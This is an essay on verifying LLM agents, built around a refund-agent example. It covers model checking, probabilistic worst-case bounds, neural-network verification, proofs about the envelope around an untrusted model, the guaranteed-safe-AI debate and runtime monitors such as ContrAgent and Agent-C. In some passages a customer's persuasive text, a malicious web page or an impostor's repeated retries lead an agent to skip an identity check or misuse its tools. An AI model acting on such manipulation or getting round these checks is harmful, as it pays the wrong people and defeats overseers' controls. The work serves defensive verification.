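# Certifying Nondeterministic Agents in Advance or Explaining Them Afterward

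## What it means to vouch for an agent whose runs differ

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by choosing an action, carrying it out, and using the result to choose the next one. In most current agents, a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text based on patterns in its training data, chooses the actions. Companies use such agents to write software, answer customers and move money. An agent given the same task twice may take two different paths, which makes it hard to vouch for. A developer can try to show before deployment that every path the agent could take stays within stated limits. Alternatively, an investigator can reconstruct and explain the agent's path after something has happened.

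Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide an agent into three parts. The model does the planning, the harness turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text, and the scaffold supplies tools and memory. The loop between model and world makes the whole system an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, uses this loop to distinguish agents from one-off model calls and from fixed scripts, which continue in the same way whatever results they get. The loop also lets small differences grow, because the model's output at step three is part of its input at step four.

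### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refund requests. The agent has five tools, which let it look up an order, check the customer's identity, issue a refund, send a message, or pass the case to staff. Each run deals with one customer, each step is one tool call, and the harness stops the run after 20 steps. The shop sets two rules. The agent must not issue a refund before the customer has passed an identity check, and refunds to any one customer must total at most £100. The shop's database holds each customer's running total, so each run's starting state includes it.

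Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents of roughly this kind in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times on each task at a simulated customer-service desk, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. The constraints included checking customers' identities and getting amounts right. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, though another language model did the judging, which adds some error.

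### Why the same request takes different paths

An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the surrounding software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice it often doesn't. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with hosted models, lists the reasons: providers process requests in batches, which can alter the rounding; they replace the low-level code that does the arithmetic; and they sometimes update the model without telling anyone.

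Differences between runs of the same agent can be large enough to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs by testing agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks, with three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. One agent at temperature zero solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst pass and 25.2% on its best. In one pair of runs with the same task and settings, the model produced the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

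All three models were open ones, which anyone can download. Rabanser and colleagues found little sign that the leading commercial models released up to mid-2026 were more consistent. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones. Some of that variation is ordinary sampling, because the reasoning models ran at their providers' default settings. They also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order. This is a problem for the refund agent because the identity rule is about the order of its actions.

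Runs can also differ because of events outside the model, such as a payment service timing out, an order changing status, or a supplier renaming a field. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, removes most of these by running on a simulated clock with fixed random seeds and temperature zero. Its runs still differed, but eight tasks accounted for most of the variation, and the other 25 came out nearly the same each time. Those eight put the agent under tight expiry times or limits on how often it could call a service. A shop that tested its refund agent only on easy requests might therefore see no variation and wrongly conclude that the agent's runs don't differ.

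Other agents can also make an agent's runs differ. Suppose a customer opens two chat windows and two copies of the refund agent answer. Each reads a running total of £0 and pays £60. The customer now has £120, although each copy's log looks proper.

### Continuations with odds and without

Computer scientists distinguish nondeterministic systems from probabilistic ones, though people often conflate the two. A system is nondeterministic if it can continue in more than one way from the same state. It is probabilistic if each continuation also has a known or estimable probability. The standard model that combines both is the Markov decision process. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes it as a nondeterministic choice of action, followed by a move to the next state according to fixed probabilities. The nondeterministic choice can represent an adversary or missing information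 about which process runs first. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), an overview of the method for autonomous systems, uses probability to model uncertainty in the environment and nondeterminism to model decisions.

We can assign a probability to the refund agent's payment service failing, such as once in 200 calls, but not to the customer's next message, because a fraudster will pick whichever message works. The model's output does have probabilities, token by token, but they shift with every word the customer types and every unannounced update to the model. Suppose the agent skips the identity check once in 10,000 runs on ordinary messages and once in two runs on a particular forged one. The overall chance of a skipped check could then be anywhere between those figures, depending on who writes in.

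An analyst can assume the model might output anything and check whether the rule still holds, or fix a population of customers and a version of the model and count failures. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a middle course using "uncertain" Markov models, which allow for doubt about probabilities estimated from data.

### Runs, behaviour space and specification

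A run, or trace, is one execution of an agent from task to finish, seen as a sequence of states, model outputs and actions. The behaviour space is the set of all runs the agent could produce in a given setting. The newsletter Computer Things gives a small example in which a program sets x to 1, then either adds 1 or subtracts 1, then sets x to 10. The program's behaviour space contains two runs, 1 → 2 → 10 and 1 → 0 → 10.

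A specification is a precise statement of what runs must or must not do. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) also treats a specification as a set, consisting of all sequences that comply with it. A program satisfies the specification if every run in its behaviour space is in that set. The two-run program satisfies "x ends at 10" but fails "x never drops below 1", because x drops below 1 in one of its runs.

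With two runs, anyone can check by listing them, but the refund agent has far too many for that. Five tools over 20 steps give 5²⁰ sequences of tool calls, about 9.5 × 10¹³, and a computer that checked a million sequences a second would need three years. That counts only the names of the tools. If each refund call also carries an amount, in whole pence from 1p to £100, there are 10,004 options at each step and the count passes 10⁸⁰, which still excludes what the tools return and what the customer types.

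Most of these differences don't matter, however. Two runs that differ only in how they word an apology are equivalent under both of the shop's rules. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) build a design method on this idea in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*. The developer decides beforehand which properties of a result later steps will use, treats results that agree on those properties as equivalent, and lets everything else vary. A fixed check then determines whether the result may take effect. The shop has to run this check before it sends a refund, and Mandl and colleagues say the same of any irreversible effect.

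Writing the specification is harder than it looks because plain rules are ambiguous. "Before an identity check" could mean before the agent runs the check or before the customer passes it. On the first reading, an agent could run the check, see it fail, pay anyway and still comply. The specification must also settle whether a voucher counts as a refund. Using an LLM to translate plain rules into formal ones doesn't yet solve this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations kept the intended meaning. The exact figures may not carry over to other benchmarks or formal languages, but even a sound proof about the wrong rule doesn't show that the agent follows the intended one.

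### Safety and liveness

Both of the shop's rules are safety properties: they require that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider make this exact. If a run σ breaks a safety property P, then there is a step i after which nothing can repair it, so that every continuation β of the first i steps also breaks P:

σ ⊭ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β : σᵢβ ⊭ P

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", and ⊭ means "does not satisfy". The refund agent's irreparable step is either a refund issued before a check has passed or a payment that takes the total over £100.

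A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer gets an answer. Here no unfinished run is beyond hope. Whatever the agent has done so far, call it α, some continuation would still satisfy the property:

∀α ∃β : αβ ⊨ P

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "Every valid claimant gets a refund, and only after a check," the safety property is that no refund comes before a check, and the liveness property is that every valid claimant eventually gets a refund. An agent that never pays anyone obeys both of the shop's rules, so a shop that wants a useful agent must also require a liveness property.

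"The customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. With the 20-step limit, it becomes "the customer gets an answer within 20 steps", and a run that reaches its last step without an answer has failed at a definite point that someone can observe.

### Three claims

Write B for the behaviour space, r for a run and φ for the specification. Someone who vouches for an agent might be making any of these claims:

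- The universal claim: ∀r ∈ B, r ⊨ φ. Every run that the agent can produce satisfies the rule.
- The rate claim: Pr(r ⊭ φ) ≤ p. A run from a stated population of tasks breaks the rule with probability at most p.
- The causal claim: Pr(e | h) > Pr(e | h′). Here e is something that the agent did, h is the run up to that point, and h′ is the same history with some factor C taken out. The agent did what it did because of C, in the sense that without C it would have done so less often, or never.

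A sound proof of the universal claim is the strongest of these for the property it proves. It shows that p is zero, and it also covers each single run. If no run can pay before a check, then last Tuesday's run didn't. But the proof covers only that property, so it can't be used to explain to a customer why the agent turned down a valid request if φ contains nothing about valid requests. It also holds only if B contains everything the deployed agent can do. If a recorded run breaks a rule that someone has "proved", then an assumption or the proof itself is wrong, and someone has to investigate that run to find out which.

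The rate claim doesn't imply the universal claim unless p is zero, and even then a breach of probability zero may still be possible when the behaviour space is infinite. We also can't use the rate claim to judge a single event. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) compares guarantees, statistical evidence and explanation as tools of accountability, and points out that a system's overall performance cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. If a refund agent breaks a rule in one run out of 100,000, the low rate doesn't change the fact that it broke the rule in that run.

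A causal claim about why one run went wrong is likewise little help in estimating how many others would. A single recorded breach refutes the universal claim that no breach will occur, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that breaches are rare.

### Who needs which claim

A buyer has to decide before any harm has occurred, and will want to combine proved claims with tested ones. Suppose the developer has proved that the £100 limit holds in every run, and tests support a rate of at most one missed identity check in 100,000 runs. Over a million runs a year, the buyer can expect at most ten missed checks, and so at most £1,000 paid out without an identity check. Without the proved limit, the rate would not limit the loss. How much assurance a buyer needs depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds nine times in ten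 and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable on its own.

A customer whose refund went to a stranger has little use for knowing how often that happens. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, people who ask for an explanation want to know the main factors in a decision, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases ended differently. The last question is awkward for an agent whose runs differ, because the outcomes may have differed by chance, with no relevant difference between the cases. Doshi-Velez and colleagues listed reproducibility among the strengths of AI systems in 2017, but hosted LLM agents are not reproducible by default. "Like cases get like treatment" also differs from the shop's two rules because it compares runs with one another (computer scientists call this a hyperproperty), so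 inspecting a single run can't show that the agent follows it.

The engineer wants to know the cause of a failure in order to remove it. Suppose a run skipped the identity check because the customer wrote that a colleague had already done it. Deleting that sentence and restarting the model may well produce a correct run. That would support the causal claim, but it wouldn't test whether other persuasive sentences have the same effect. A better repair is to change the envelope, meaning the tools, permissions and checks around the model. For example, the refund tool could reject any call unless the database holds a passed check for that customer. The agent then can't refund an unchecked customer, whatever the customer writes or the model outputs, provided that the check works and the agent has no other way to pay.

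## Proving that no permitted run can break a rule

Once the refund tool rejects unchecked customers, the shop can try to prove that no run gets around this check. The most common method is model checking. An analyst describes the system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, and a program checks every state those moves can reach. If none of those states breaks the rule, no run does. The "model" here is the description of the system, not the language model.

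### Model checking the refund agent

The refund agent has too many possible runs to list, but the shop's two rules depend only on whether the customer has passed an identity check and how much the customer has received. Suppose that the tool pays only in multiples of £10, and that a check counts only for the run in which the customer passed it. The total then has 11 possible values, from £0 to £100, and the check has two, which makes 22 states. One more state, "violation", covers any run in which the agent has paid an unchecked customer or paid more than £100 in total. These states leave out everything else, including the customer's story and the agent's wording.

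Write a state as (c, t), where c is "yes" or "no" and t is the total. The moves are:

- Looking up an order, sending a message or passing the case to staff leaves (c, t) as it was.
- An identity check leads from (no, t) to (yes, t) if the customer passes, and changes nothing otherwise.
- A refund of £a leads from (yes, t) to (yes, t + a) if t + a ≤ 100. In every other case the tool rejects the call and nothing changes.

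This description doesn't specify how the LLM chooses, so the agent may take any action in any state, including actions that no competent model would take.

The search begins with the 11 "no" states, because a run can start with any running total. One move from these adds the 11 "yes" states. A second move adds no new states, because every refund the tool accepts leads to a "yes" state at or below £100. No later move can add any either, so the search is complete and "violation" is unreachable. This proves the universal claim for both rules and for runs of any length, not just 20 steps. Counting in pence instead would give 20,002 states, still very few for a computer.

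If the tool has a mistake, the search produces an example. Suppose a programmer made the tool check whether the old total is below £100 but forgot to add the new refund. A customer who has already received £90 then passes the check and gets another £20, so the search reaches "violation" in two moves. The program prints this path, and the programmer can see what to fix.

The description also treats reading the total and paying as a single step. If they are separate steps, a customer with two chat windows can still collect £60 from each. To capture this, the analyst must record the total last read in each window, which is one of 11 values or nothing yet. That makes 22 × 12 × 12 = 3,168 states, and the search finds the double payment. Ten windows would need 22 × 12¹⁰ states, about 1.4 × 10¹². Computer scientists call this growth state explosion, and it is the main practical limit on model checking.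 In this case, locking the total in the database while the tool reads it and pays fixes both problems. No payment can then be based on an old total, so 22 states are enough however many windows the customer opens.

Plans are harder to check than tools. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and that methods for checking workflows before they start require them to be finite and fixed in advance. But most deployed agents decide what to do as they go. Checking a fixed workflow can be quick and worthwhile. AgentProof, a tool in their review, took less than a second on workflows of up to 5,000 nodes, and 55% of the 18 workflows it examined failed a rule about human approval.

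### What the proof leaves out

If the agent writes to a customer, "We have sent you £500," it breaks neither rule, because sending a message doesn't change the state. The shop could add a rule against false promises, but it would need a definition of "promise" that a program can apply to any sentence the LLM might write.

An impostor with stolen documents exposes a different kind of gap. If the impostor passes the check, the state changes from "no" to "yes" exactly as it would for the real customer. The proof covers only the database record, but the shop cares who is actually in the chat. Similarly, if the payment company processes one £60 request twice, the database total is £60 but the customer has £120. The proof is still correct in all these cases, but the 22 states don't match the world, and a certificate should list these gaps among its assumptions.

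### The worst probability over all choices

The shop can include the impostor in the model if it can estimate how often impostors pass the check. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others. The model then has probabilities for the check's results but not for the LLM's choices. Probabilistic model checking handles both by calculating the highest probability of a bad outcome over every way of making those choices.

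Let Vₙ be the highest probability that an impostor gets paid when n steps remain and no check has succeeded yet. Getting paid takes at least two steps, a check and a refund, so V₀ = V₁ = 0. With more steps left, the agent can either try the check again or waste a step:

Vₙ = max(Vₙ₋₁, 0.01 + 0.99 Vₙ₋₁)

Every retry increases the shop's risk. Over 20 steps the agent can run the check 19 times and then pay, which gives V₂₀ = 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17.4%. An agent that ran the check once per customer during testing would have shown a rate of only 1%. The 17.4% figure applies when an impostor can persuade the agent to keep retrying.

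If the tool locks after three failed attempts, the worst case falls to 1 − 0.99³, about 3.0%. If the shop thinks the 1% could be as high as 2%, the bound becomes 5.9%. The lock has to apply to the customer's account, not the run, or the impostor can open a new chat and try again.

Assigning probabilities to the LLM's free choices as well would give an expected failure rate instead of a worst case. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, rejects this option for most deployments because it requires a faithful probabilistic model of the LLM, and companies that keep their models' weights private don't provide what an analyst would need to build one.

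### Proofs about the network itself

Other researchers try to prove properties of the neural network itself. The classic case is ACAS Xu, a system that gives aircraft turn advisories to avoid collisions. Researchers built 45 small networks for it, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible advisories. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires, roughly, that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

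A verifier can't check every input individually, because inputs vary continuously. Each neuron outputs max(0, x), so it is either off or passes its input along unchanged. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check over a whole region of inputs. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

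Verifiers avoid most of these patterns by calculating bounds. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Each output lies between 0 and 1, so a + b is at most 2. That bound is too loose to prove that a + b never exceeds 1.5, so the verifier splits the inputs at zero. When x is negative, a is 0, and when x is positive, b is 0, so the sum is at most 1 in both halves. Two cases are enough here, but large networks are hard because the bounds get looser with every layer and the number of splits multiplies.

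Verification tools have improved substantially since 2017. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave each tool 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, but the tools only had to check whether changing the pixels of one given image, from a single pixel to all of them, could change its label. In the benchmark for transformers, the architecture behind LLMs, the two networks had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify. An agent model with 27 billion parameters, which is modest by current standards, is more than 350,000 times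 larger than either.

A proof can also fail because the verifier is wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and one of its benchmarks hides counterexamples to catch tools that "prove" false properties. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to a boundary can therefore count as valid or invalid depending on how the machine does its arithmetic.

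Verifying a refund agent would need more than larger verifiers, because someone must also define the inputs the rule covers as a region of numbers. For an aircraft, "straight ahead and approaching" is a range of angles and speeds, but nobody knows how to write a range for "a customer who falsely claims that a colleague has done the check". A benchmark called safeNLP shows the progress so far. It generates variations of a sentence, converts each into a list of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The verifier then has to show that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A variation that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

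Even where the inputs are easy to describe, a proof about a network isn't yet a proof about an agent. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, show how to get from one to the other, using a car that a network steers in a strong crosswind. The road extends from −3 to 3. The network receives the previous and current sensor readings, s and s′, and outputs a change in velocity, c. They assume that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 and that the wind changes by at most 1 per time step. A neural network verifier then has to prove one fact, for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25:

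|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

If the car's true positions were p and then p′, the equations of motion put its next position at 2p′ − p + c, plus the change in the wind. Using sensor readings instead of true positions changes this result by at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 from the centre, and the car is still on the road. The same argument applies at every later step, so it covers a drive of any length, as long as the wind never changes by more than 1 in a step.

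### Proving the envelope around an untrusted model

Proofs about language-model agents usually leave the LLM itself unverified. The analyst treats the LLM as an adversary that might output anything and proves that the envelope still prevents the agent from breaking a rule, as in the 22-state proof. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the LLM's size, and it still holds after an unannounced update to the LLM as long as the envelope stays the same.

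Metere applies the idea to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill has a manifest that declares its capabilities, such as reading files or contacting a website. The goal is to prove that the skill never uses a capability outside this list. The method has three layers.

In one layer, a program reads the scripts without running them and works out the largest set of effects they could have. Where a script uses an unknown value, the analysis substitutes a summary, such as "some file in this folder". Where a script constructs and runs new code, the analysis assumes that the new code could have any effect. These approximations can cause false alarms, but a sound analysis never misses an effect. In Metere's worked example, a skill for summarising web pages had declared that it would contact a site and read files, but the analysis found that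 it also wrote files to a cache folder.

Another layer covers the LLM's tool calls. Every call must pass through one function in the harness, which accepts only calls that use a declared capability. Metere enforces this restriction with a refinement type, an ordinary data type plus a logical condition, such as "an integer between 0 and 255". The compiler rejects the harness's code unless it can prove that the condition always holds. If a malicious web page takes control of the LLM, the LLM can still output a call to an undeclared tool, but no path through the code executes it.

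The remaining layer, bounded model checking, looks for a violation in any sequence of calls up to a fixed length, which is 100 in the worked example. A violation here is a change to the world that no approved call in the log accounts for. This layer expresses the search as a formula for a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true at once. If they can't, no sequence within that limit contains a violation. For longer sessions, Metere relies on a check that runs while the agent is working.

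This kind of containment would be too weak for the refund agent. It would prove that the agent uses only its five tools, but the agent could still use one of them to refund £5,000 to a stranger. The shop would have to add its own conditions to the refund call, covering the customer and the amount.

Metere's main theorem is also slightly stronger than the layers can guarantee. Metere defines containment over every capability that appears in a run, including those in requests that the harness refused. An LLM that may output anything can always request an undeclared capability, so no harness can guarantee containment in this sense. The argument does support the weaker claim that no undeclared capability takes effect, which is what a buyer would care about.

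Metere acknowledges gaps in the guarantee. The LLM can reveal a secret in an ordinary message, the world can change between the approval of a call and its execution, and someone can trick or pressure a person into approving a call. The proof also assumes that the harness software is correct.

The released code, from Metere's own company, is less rigorous than the theorems. By default it searches scripts for text patterns, checks tool calls as they arrive, and lists sequences of calls one by one. Pattern matching can miss an effect inside an unfamiliar library. Listing works for up to about eight calls with ten capabilities, which is 11⁸ or about 2.1 × 10⁸ sequences, but 100 calls with three capabilities would give 4¹⁰⁰ or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, too many to list. The heavier tools can replace these defaults, so a buyer who sees the label "formal" on a skill should ask which tools were used to check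 it.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) instead uses formal methods to train coding agents. The agent writes a plan for its task, and an LLM translates the plan into Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. The translation divides the work into stages, each with conditions that must hold when the stage ends. After the run, an LLM assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage. Ordinary code then checks the conditions where it can, and an LLM judges the rest. The verdicts become rewards in training.

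The researchers acknowledge that their method constrains behaviour from the outside without examining the LLM's internal computation, and that it doesn't operate while a deployed agent is working. They also have no formal guarantee for the translation into Lean, the division into stages or the LLM's judgments. When they had another model review 1,200 runs, it found errors in 8.03% of the conditions, 6.21% of the assignments of steps to stages, and 4.84% of the verdicts on stages. Runs averaged about five stages, so if the errors were independent, more than a fifth of runs would contain at least one wrong verdict. The agents still improved with training despite these errors, but a certificate about every run can't be based on verdicts that are sometimes wrong.

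### When translation changes the rule

Every proof in this area depends on someone turning an ordinary rule into a formal one. Dantas and colleagues call this step the bottleneck. Their main evidence is the planning-language benchmark on which most translations changed the original meaning.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) tested whether language models could translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as restacking blocks, into PDDL, the standard language for planning software. The benchmark converted each answer and the correct version into graphs and checked whether the two matched. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planning program could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best result, 34.2%, came from a version of the open model Gemma 2 with extra training on the task.

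These are 2024 models, and their low scores are partly due to one recurring mistake, adding object types that weren't in the task's vocabulary. Later models do well on an easier version of the job. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) supplied the vocabulary and the list of objects and asked only for the goal. Six models from 2025 got 92% to 96% of 90 goals right. Half of the goals couldn't be expressed in that vocabulary, so the correct response was to refuse, but each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of these. This error is especially dangerous for a safety rule, because the result looks like a finished specification.

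Automatic checks help less than one might hope. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) let models revise their answers using error messages and criticism from a second LLM. The answers often passed every check but still differed from the reference version, even with the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Some of those differences may be harmless, but a company writing a new rule has no reference version, so it can't tell which ones are.

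All three studies are about planning tasks, but the same type of error can occur in a safety rule. Suppose an LLM turns "refunds to any one customer must total at most £100" into "no refund may exceed £100". An agent that refunds the same customer £100 five times breaks the first rule but satisfies the second. A model checker would correctly prove that the agent follows the second rule, giving the shop what Dantas and colleagues call false assurance. A better solver would not fix this. Showing the shop's manager some runs that the formal rule allows would probably be more useful, because someone who sees five refunds to one customer will spot the mistake without reading any logic.

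### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty. In the smaller case of the car in the crosswind, the world model is the equations of motion with their limits on wind and sensor error, the specification is the requirement to stay on the road, and the verifier is the software that checks the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees for AI systems in high-stakes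 uses.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. If the model is bad, a system can be dangerous even when the proof is valid. Engineers can write good equations for a car, but to prove that a DNA sequence will never harm anyone, they would need a working model of human biology, and measurements of the starting conditions that nobody has.

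The main reply is that a world model can leave open whatever is uncertain, provided that the proof covers every possibility left open. The refund model doesn't predict what the LLM will do, and the car's designers set bounds on the wind rather than forecasting it. A system could also switch to a simple, safe mode when it observes something that its world model rules out.

I think this reply answers the demand for a complete model, but the more a model leaves open, the fewer systems anyone can prove safe. If the model allows wind of any strength, no controller can be proved to keep the car on the road. The disagreement is therefore about whether, for a given use, a model can be loose enough to be true and still tight enough to prove something useful. Such a model exists for a payment tool. For an agent that advises or persuades people, the model would have to include how people react to what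 they read, and nobody has come close to building one.

The other major objection is that harm has no formal definition, though strictly speaking it has some. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who is also one of Dalrymple's co-authors, published one in 2022. Under their definition, roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than a default. But the definition takes as given a causal model, a measure of how good each outcome is and the default, and people disagree about all three.

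Supporters can answer that a specification can leave out harm and instead limit the temperature of a reactor, the voltage on a grid or the money that leaves an account. Limits like these are much easier to state and to prove, but an agent can respect every limit on the list and still do damage in some way that the list omits. More limits would cover more cases, but no proof can establish that the list is complete. AI systems that write proofs could make verification much easier without solving this problem or the problem of the world model.

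Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that tests, the alternative to their approach, can't rule out failures in situations that the testers never tried. This is true, and it is a good reason to want proofs for systems that could do irreversible damage. But the people who build a world model face a similar difficulty, because they have to think of everything the model must allow for.

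## Checking a rule while the agent is running

A developer who can't think of everything an agent might do can still check what it does. In runtime verification, a second program, the monitor, runs alongside the agent, reads each action and compares the run so far with a formal rule. The monitor doesn't search all the possible runs, so it doesn't matter how many there are or how large the language model is. However, its verdict covers only the run it has read.

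### Turning a rule into a monitor

Monitors usually take their rules in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", and U means "until". The shop's identity rule becomes:

(¬refund U pass) ∨ G ¬refund

In words, either the agent issues no refund until the customer has passed a check, or it issues no refund at all.

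Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present a system called ContrAgent that turns rules like this into finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each action. The identity rule needs three states:

- Unchecked, where every run starts. A passed check leads to Checked, a refund leads to Broken, and any other action changes nothing.
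- Checked. No later action can break the rule, so the automaton stays here.
- Broken. No later action can repair the run, so the automaton stays here too.

The monitor answers "not yet known" in the first state, "satisfied" in the second and "violated" in the third. Suppose the refund tool doesn't yet have its own check. The monitor then gives these verdicts on a good run and a bad one:

| Step | Good run | Verdict | Bad run | Verdict |
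|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | Not yet known | Looks up the order | Not yet known |
| 2 | Runs the check, customer fails | Not yet known | Sends a message | Not yet known |
| 3 | Runs the check, customer passes | Satisfied | Refunds £40 | Violated |
| 4 | Refunds £40 | Satisfied | Runs the check, customer passes | Violated |

The customer in the bad run passes the check, but one step too late. Each verdict takes one lookup in the table, no matter how long the run has lasted.

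For the £100 limit, the monitor has to track the running total. If refunds come in multiples of £10, that takes 11 states plus one for a breach. The monitor returns "not yet known" until the run ends or the total goes over £100. It never returns "satisfied" during a run, because the agent could always issue another refund.

### Rules that a monitor can decide

Some rules never get a definite verdict while the run continues. One example is "whenever the customer asks a question, the agent eventually answers it", or G(question → F answer). The agent may still answer any open question, and even if it has answered them all, the customer may ask another and get no reply. The verdict is therefore "not yet known" at every point in every run. Computer scientists call a rule monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would settle it. The rule about questions is not monitorable,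 but both of the shop's rules are.

Because a customer-service session ends, even a rule that every question must eventually be answered can be checked. Xiao and colleagues keep such a rule pending while the agent works and count it as broken if the session closes with a question unanswered, but by then the customer has gone. A deadline, such as an answer within three steps, would let the shop know sooner whether the rule was broken.

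A monitor also can't check a rule that depends on something it doesn't see, such as how the agent treated similar customers in other runs. ContrAgent only accepts rules about facts that ordinary code can test, such as which tool the agent called, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. For rules about meaning, such as a ban on false promises, a developer can use another LLM as the checker, but it can make mistakes.

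### Rules that a monitor can enforce

To prevent a breach, the monitor must check each call before it takes effect. The check inside the shop's refund tool is already a small monitor of this kind.

The simplest enforcing monitor stops the run when the next action would break the rule. Fred Schneider studied such monitors in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) recounts that they can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. The monitor has to stop a rule-breaking run at some step, and its decision can depend only on the run so far, so it would also stop every other run with the same beginning. A correct monitor must not stop a run that would have satisfied the rule, so no continuation of that beginning can satisfy it.

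Stopping the agent can't enforce every safety property. "The customer gets an answer within 20 steps" is a safety property, but stopping the agent at step 20 leaves the customer without an answer.

Later researchers gave monitors more powers. An edit automaton can suppress an action, insert one of its own, or replace one action with another. In the refund agent, it could drop a forbidden refund and let the conversation continue. If the agent tried to close the chat without answering, it could insert a message saying that a member of staff will reply. It could also hold back a refund until the agent has written the receipt, then release both. These powers also let a monitor enforce some liveness properties. But according to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the rules that a finite automaton can recognise.

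An LLM agent often needs the result of one call before it can choose the next, so a monitor can't hold back many calls without stalling the run. The monitor also can't insert a correct answer to the customer's question, though it can insert a standard message.

### Agent-C: asking the model for another action

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, deal with this by making the LLM supply the replacement. Their system, Agent-C, has a rule language with five basic forms:

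- Before: whenever the agent calls A, it must already have called B.
- After: whenever the agent calls A, it must later call B.
- Seq: the run must contain A followed by B.
- Forall: every call to A must meet a condition.
- Exists: at least one call to A must meet a condition.

Developers can combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and can add conditions on arguments, earlier results and the contents of the database. The shop's identity rule would look roughly like this:

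Before(refund(customer = c), True, check(customer = d), c == d && output(check) == "passed")

The "True" means that the rule applies to every refund. Without the last condition, a failed check would be enough.

When the LLM proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the run so far and translates the run and the rules into one logical formula. A solver then looks for a continuation that satisfies the rules. If it finds one, the call goes ahead. If none exists, the call would change the automaton's verdict to "violated", so Agent-C discards it and asks for another. Agent-C does the same if the solver reaches its two-minute limit.

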